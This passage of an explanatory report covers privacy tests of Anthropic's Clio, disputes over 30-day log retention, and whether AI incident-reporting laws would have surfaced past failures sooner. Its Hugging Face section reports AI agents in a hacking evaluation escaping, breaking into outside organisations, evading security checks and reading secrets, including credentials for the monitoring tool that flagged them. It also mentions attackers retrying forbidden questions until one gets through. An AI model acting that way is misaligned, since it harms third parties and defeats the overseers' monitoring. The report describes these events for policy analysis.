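| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

The 2% figure represents two of the 100 test patients, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%. The tests did not include Clio's final privacy check. Annamalai and colleagues examined that check separately and found that it missed major leaks.

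In 2026, Anthropic commissioned privacy researchers at Imperial College London to spend two weeks trying to identify users from descriptions it planned to publish. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one group of users to a popular open-source program. In response, Anthropic will substantially raise the minimum number of users per group, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). This will make the descriptions safer but hide more rare failures.

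The two tests are consistent because they assumed different attackers. The Imperial researchers worked only from published results. Anthropic considers it possible but impractical for an attacker to plant conversations, because the attacker would not know the study's dates or questions in advance and most planted conversations would fall outside the random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers now help design the studies, so those researchers or people they know could have the dates and questions.

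Anthropic has the better argument about the risk to any particular person. An attack works only if the target's own conversation is also in the sample, which the attacker can't influence. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 1,000, any given conversation would have a 99.9% chance of being left out. But Annamalai and colleagues are right that a layered system like Clio doesn't guarantee privacy. Some other systems use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result. Tamkin and colleagues considered this difficult to apply to written descriptions.

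The choice of attacker also matters legally, because the GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data. The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines set three conditions for anonymity: nobody can single out a person's record, link it to other information about them, or infer something specific about them. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asks whether a "motivated intruder", a competent person using publicly available resources, could identify someone. Anthropic bases its standard on both. If the intruder is also assumed to be able to plant conversations, the data about the two patients in the largest test would fail the EDPB's third condition.

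### The dispute over 30 days of logs

Neither regulator's test determines how long a company may keep conversations that are not anonymous. The GDPR lets a company keep personal data for as long as its purpose requires, but sets no specific number of days. AI companies have disagreed about what detecting misuse requires.

Many business customers had contracts for zero data retention, under which the AI company deletes each request and answer after processing. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models and began keeping the text for 30 days. It argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question until one works, or use an access key stolen from a bank to send requests that look ordinary one at a time. A simple count of requests might reveal unusual use of a key, but recognising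 variations of a question requires the text or something derived from it.

Anthropic's argument supports keeping text for some time, but not necessarily for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company never claimed to need exactly 30 days. Regulated firms objected that they would have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. They also did not want Anthropic's employees to read privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety.

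OpenAI took the customers' side in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026). The company agreed that serious risks may appear only across several interactions, but proposed that software look for them without OpenAI's staff seeing the text. Either the customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that the customer holds. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns only its type and severity. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that outsiders could not check this claim before OpenAI published the technical details, and that the scheme does not cover consumer accounts.

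Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), monitoring data will stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Eligible customers can use two of the affected models with zero retention until the system is ready. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) describes this as a retreat under pressure from customers. Anthropic evidently decided it could do without stored logs from these customers for a few months, which weakens its earlier case for requiring logs from everyone.

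Both schemes change where the logs are kept, but the logs still exist. If 100 companies each keep their own, a leak at one exposes only that company's conversations, but there are 100 sets of logs to protect. Some companies will keep theirs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where 302.ai left its files open.

Customers also take over work that the AI company used to do. Help Net Security explains that under Anthropic's scheme, alerts go to the customer, whose staff must review them. This works well when an access key is stolen, since the customer has every reason to block it, but less well when the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, because no one at Anthropic will read the conversations.

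### What early deletion can destroy

In July 2026, Anthropic could trace its models' breaches of three organisations back to April only because it still had the records of its tests. If it had deleted records after 30 days, those from April would have been gone by the end of May. Unless the organisations had kept their own logs, Anthropic could not have established what its models had done or told the organisations what to repair.

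Those were records of tests, which contain few private conversations, so Anthropic could keep them with little risk to anyone's privacy. Customers' conversations are a harder case. Anthropic's 30-day rule exempts text flagged by its automatic systems, but a silent failure triggers no flag, so its records are deleted on schedule. In *Evaluation Blindness*, the five failures with misleading measurements took a median of 30 days to detect. For about half of them, a 30-day log would already have started losing the earliest records of the failure by the time the operator recognised it.

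An operator can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of a record for different periods.

| Record | What it can show later | Harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | What the system said | High, because people type private things |
| Coded account numbers of the user and of the data shown | Whose data went to whom | Low, if the list of codes stays secret |
| Outside servers that an agent contacted | Which organisations to warn | Low for most users, but useful to an attacker |
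| Weekly counts of errors and complaints | When a problem began | Very low |

The travel company might delete conversations after 30 days but keep the coded account numbers for a year. If a customer complained in the third month that a stranger had turned up at her door, the company could find out whether the chatbot had shown her booking to someone else, and to whom, but not whether the answer had included her address.

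## Would reporting laws have brought these failures to light sooner?

Reporting laws would probably not have revealed most of these failures much sooner, because the time limit for reporting usually starts when a company or agency becomes aware of a failure. Of the four cases tested here, Robodebt is the only one in which a report would have been due long before the failure ended. The ChatGPT leak, Grok's images and the break-in at Hugging Face were already public by the time a report would have been due.

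### What the main laws require

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on a system's provider, the organisation that develops it or markets it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the current wording of the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those used to decide on welfare benefits. An incident is serious if it leads to any of the following, according to the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote:

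- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*Article 55* of the same Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents too.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most advanced models and share a definition of a "critical safety incident". The definition includes deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls when this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

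| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | None; the provider must monitor a high-risk system throughout its lifetime | Continuous | The provider keeps the data and a monitoring plan | In effect from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | As for Article 72 |
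| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a model that has systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since August 2025 |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours | Privacy regulator | Since May 2018 |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Since January 2026 |
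| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 |
| US crash-reporting order | Certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance | Five days for serious crashes, since a 2025 amendment | NHTSA | Since 2021 |

The dates for Articles 72 and 73 are an inference, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does not postpone them by name. In July 2026, it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk until 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. No system is legally high-risk until those rules apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates for the high-risk rules as a whole.

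By the summer of 2026, several EU countries had also yet to appoint the authorities that are to receive the reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The Commission had published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 but had not issued a final version.

### The ChatGPT leak

The GDPR was in force in March 2023 and would have covered the leak if it affected people in the EU. The exposure of subscribers' personal details would have triggered the duty to report. If OpenAI became aware of the breach on 20 March, the day it took ChatGPT offline, its report was due by 23 March.

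The known exposure of payment details lasted nine hours, and the deadline for reporting it was 72 hours. Those 72 hours could not have started before OpenAI knew of the leak, so the deadline could not have shortened the leak.

The AI Act would add little if the same leak happened today. A general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system. Article 55 might apply if a leak of personal data counts as a breach of fundamental-rights rules, but the fault was in the software around the model, and it's unclear whether such a fault counts as an incident with the model.

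### Robodebt

Applying the AI Act to Robodebt is hypothetical, since the scheme was Australian and ended before the Act existed. If the Act had applied, the first question would have been whether the program was AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. The European Commission says this can include systems that reason from rules written by human experts, so the logic trees of Michigan's MiDAS might qualify. Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, which is ordinary arithmetic, so it would probably have been outside the Act.

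If the reporting law had covered Australia's Robodebt scheme, a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights would have triggered the duty to report. If the 15-day deadline had begun with Terry Carney's first tribunal ruling against the scheme's method, on 8 March 2017, a report would have been due on 23 March, 32 months before the government gave it up.

Reporting Carney's rulings to a regulator would have been an improvement, because they were not public. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a market surveillance authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. But the department would first have had to accept that the ruling revealed a serious incident, and its conduct suggests that it would have denied this.

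A similar European scheme could still avoid the reporting duty for years. If a public authority was already using a high-risk system before the new rules apply, it has until 2 August 2030 to make the system comply with the Act, unless it significantly changes the design sooner.

### Grok's images

Image editing is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, so Article 73 would not have applied to Grok. Article 55 might have applied, if xAI's model had systemic risk and the images breached people's fundamental rights. Article 55 was already in force, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce it only on 2 August 2026, seven months after the incident.

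A report would have revealed little, because Grok posted the images publicly and Ofcom contacted X about them on 5 January. If "without undue delay" had meant within 15 days of that contact, the report would have been due by 20 January, after X had restricted the feature twice.

By contrast, the EU's ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent, in force since 2 December 2026, does not depend on what the provider knows. If such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, the provider may not put the system on the market without reasonable safeguards. The regulation's introduction lists abuse detection among the possible safeguards. The ban could therefore have applied before Grok made its first such image.

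But the ban would not have covered all three million images. For adults, it covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and it excludes partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. The estimate included images of people in swimwear and underwear. A separate part of the ban covers child sexual abuse material.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

SB 53 was in force in July 2026, and its definition of a critical safety incident applies whether or not the developer has released the model. Nobody died or was injured, so the clause on deception is the most relevant. The Next Web reports that METR and Redwood Research found the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, which supports using that clause. Inside OpenAI, the agents had also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert about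 them.

But the clause excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The task in ExploitGym is to hack, not to deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion may not apply. OpenAI could argue, though, that evading security checks is part of hacking. It's also uncertain whether the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk.

If the clause applied, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a report was due by 4 August. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, two weeks before that date.

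A report could have come before the break-in only if the reporting period had started earlier. If the escape an OpenAI team noticed around 26 May had counted as a critical safety incident, a report would have been due by 10 June, 31 days before the break-in. Someone would have had to write down what the team saw, and the managers who later let the tests resume might have read it. But staff treated the escape as a security flaw to fix, so they would probably not have classified it as critical.

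Article 55 is a less likely basis for a report, because the break-in would have had to count as serious harm to property or as another of the Act's serious incidents. OpenAI's research model may also be outside the Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research before they reach the market.

But a model kept in-house is not always exempt. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models used only in certain internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk. A model that staff use in a working internal tool might therefore count as on the market, while one that is only tested probably would not. The duty would apply more clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the evaluation, once OpenAI had released it in the EU.

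### Why deadlines shorten secrecy more than detection

An authority that depends on the operator's report learns of a failure after two delays:

Time until the authority knows = detection delay + time taken to report

A reporting deadline limits only the time between discovering a failure and reporting it. If the ChatGPT leak went unnoticed for nine hours, the regulator could learn of it as late as 81 hours after it began under a 72-hour deadline. A 24-hour deadline would reduce this to 33 hours, but the leak would still have lasted nine hours.

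| Case | Assumed date of awareness | Report due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT leak | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023 | OpenAI had stopped the leak three days earlier |
| Robodebt | 8 March 2017 | 23 March 2017 | The scheme still had 32 months to run |
| Grok | 5 January 2026 | 20 January 2026, if the limit were 15 days | X had restricted the feature twice |
| Hugging Face | 20 July 2026 | 4 August 2026 | OpenAI had disclosed its role |

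A reporting deadline is most useful when an operator knows about a failure and lets it continue. It could also have helped the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had entered unnoticed, but only if the authority had passed the information on to them.

Reporting deadlines that start when an operator becomes aware of a failure also give it a reason not to look for one. A company that never checks its chatbot's replies for other people's data may never learn of a breach it would have to report. European privacy regulators limit this problem by expecting organisations to act on a first alert, but that doesn't help if there is no monitoring to produce an alert.

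### Whether a duty to monitor would help

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. This duty applies even without an incident, so it can lead a provider to find a failure that nobody has complained about.

In Michigan, for example, a monitoring plan could have required random audits of the automatic fraud findings. But the Act does not prescribe such audits. It requires monitoring proportionate to the technology and its risks, and a provider might try to satisfy it with measurements that miss the failure. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply, to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. Whether the plans catch such failures will depend largely on whether the template requires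 error rates among unchallenged decisions or only general performance figures.

The provider may also lack the necessary data. A company that sells a sepsis model does not know which patients became ill unless hospitals tell it. Article 72 lets providers use data from deployers (the Act's term for organisations that use a system), but they still have to arrange to get it.

A report can also help operators other than the one that files it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. National authorities must report every serious incident to the Commission, which could then see a pattern that no single operator would recognise.

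Suppose 100 hospitals use the same faulty model, and staff at each hospital notice a suspicious case once every 60 days on average. One hospital would need about 180 days to see three cases. If every hospital reported its cases, the authority would have three after about two days. If hospitals reported only one case in ten, three reported cases would take about 18 days, plus up to 15 days for the reports to arrive. That is still much faster, but only if staff recognise the failures, which is difficult when a model fails to predict sepsis.

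Vehicle crash reports show that mandatory reporting can work. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after reports filed under the crash-reporting order helped it identify four crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare or fog. One had killed a pedestrian. Local police might have seen four crashes in different places as unrelated, but NHTSA had all the reports. This doesn't prove that Tesla had missed the pattern, or that the reports led to an earlier correction.

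The same order requires reports only of crashes, so it did not cover the Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses in Austin without hitting anyone. A rule that covered near misses would have included these events, but it would also have produced many more reports for the agency to read.

### What companies tell investors

Reports under the AI Act go to authorities, not to the public. US securities law is one of the few regimes that require companies to publish AI risks. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* tested how far these disclosures cover AI incidents.

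The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They kept the 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event. Language models labelled the incidents and filings, and their labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

The companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in an SEC filing. This count includes only filings that reported the event itself, not general warnings that AI may produce harmful content. Such warnings are far more common. For 944 incidents (49.7%), either a filing reported the incident itself or the next filing covered at least the same type of risk.

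The 1.7% does not measure the share of failures that companies detected or the share they reported to regulators. It excludes press releases, confidential reports, companies that had no SEC filings (such as OpenAI at the time), and incidents that never reached a public database. It also does not measure how often companies broke the law, because a single incident can be too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet.

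Securities filings are therefore a poor way to discover individual AI failures. They also cover some harms much better than others. Filings disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. The researchers suggest that companies disclose a harm when a lawsuit or fine could make it expensive for them.

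Companies also seldom seem to start disclosing an AI risk because of their own experience. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a type of AI risk, only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Most came after the release of ChatGPT, when many companies added AI warnings at about the same time.

Publication can still change what companies do. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research finding that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Mine injuries are easier to define and count than AI failures, so the effect might be weaker for AI.

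### Unresolved problems in incident reporting

In their July 2026 paper, Sidhu and colleagues list several open questions about reporting. The most basic is what a report is for. A few facts sent quickly are enough to alert an authority, but the operator needs time to investigate if the report has to explain the cause. The EU accepts an incomplete first report and requires a complete one later, but it isn't settled how much each report should contain, or how far reports should use fixed categories instead of free text.

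It is also unclear which incidents should be reportable. Some researchers want mandatory reports of every incident and near miss, partly because harms that look minor individually can be severe in total. Others may reasonably worry about the work this would create for authorities. OpenAI's experience in May 2026 supports including at least some near misses, since the first escapes caused no known harm outside the company but preceded a serious break-in.

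Outsiders who notice a failure also need a way to report it. Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to support voluntary reports from people without technical knowledge. The Commission's template asks only about affected users, whereas the OECD's asks about a wider range of people. Robodebt harmed welfare recipients, but its users were officials.

Reporters may also interpret the same date differently. The Commission's template asks when an incident started, when it ended and when someone detected it, but does not formally define these dates. "End" could mean the day the operator fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that reporters could mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. With clear definitions, authorities could subtract the start date from the detection date and, for the first time, compare detection delays across many operators.
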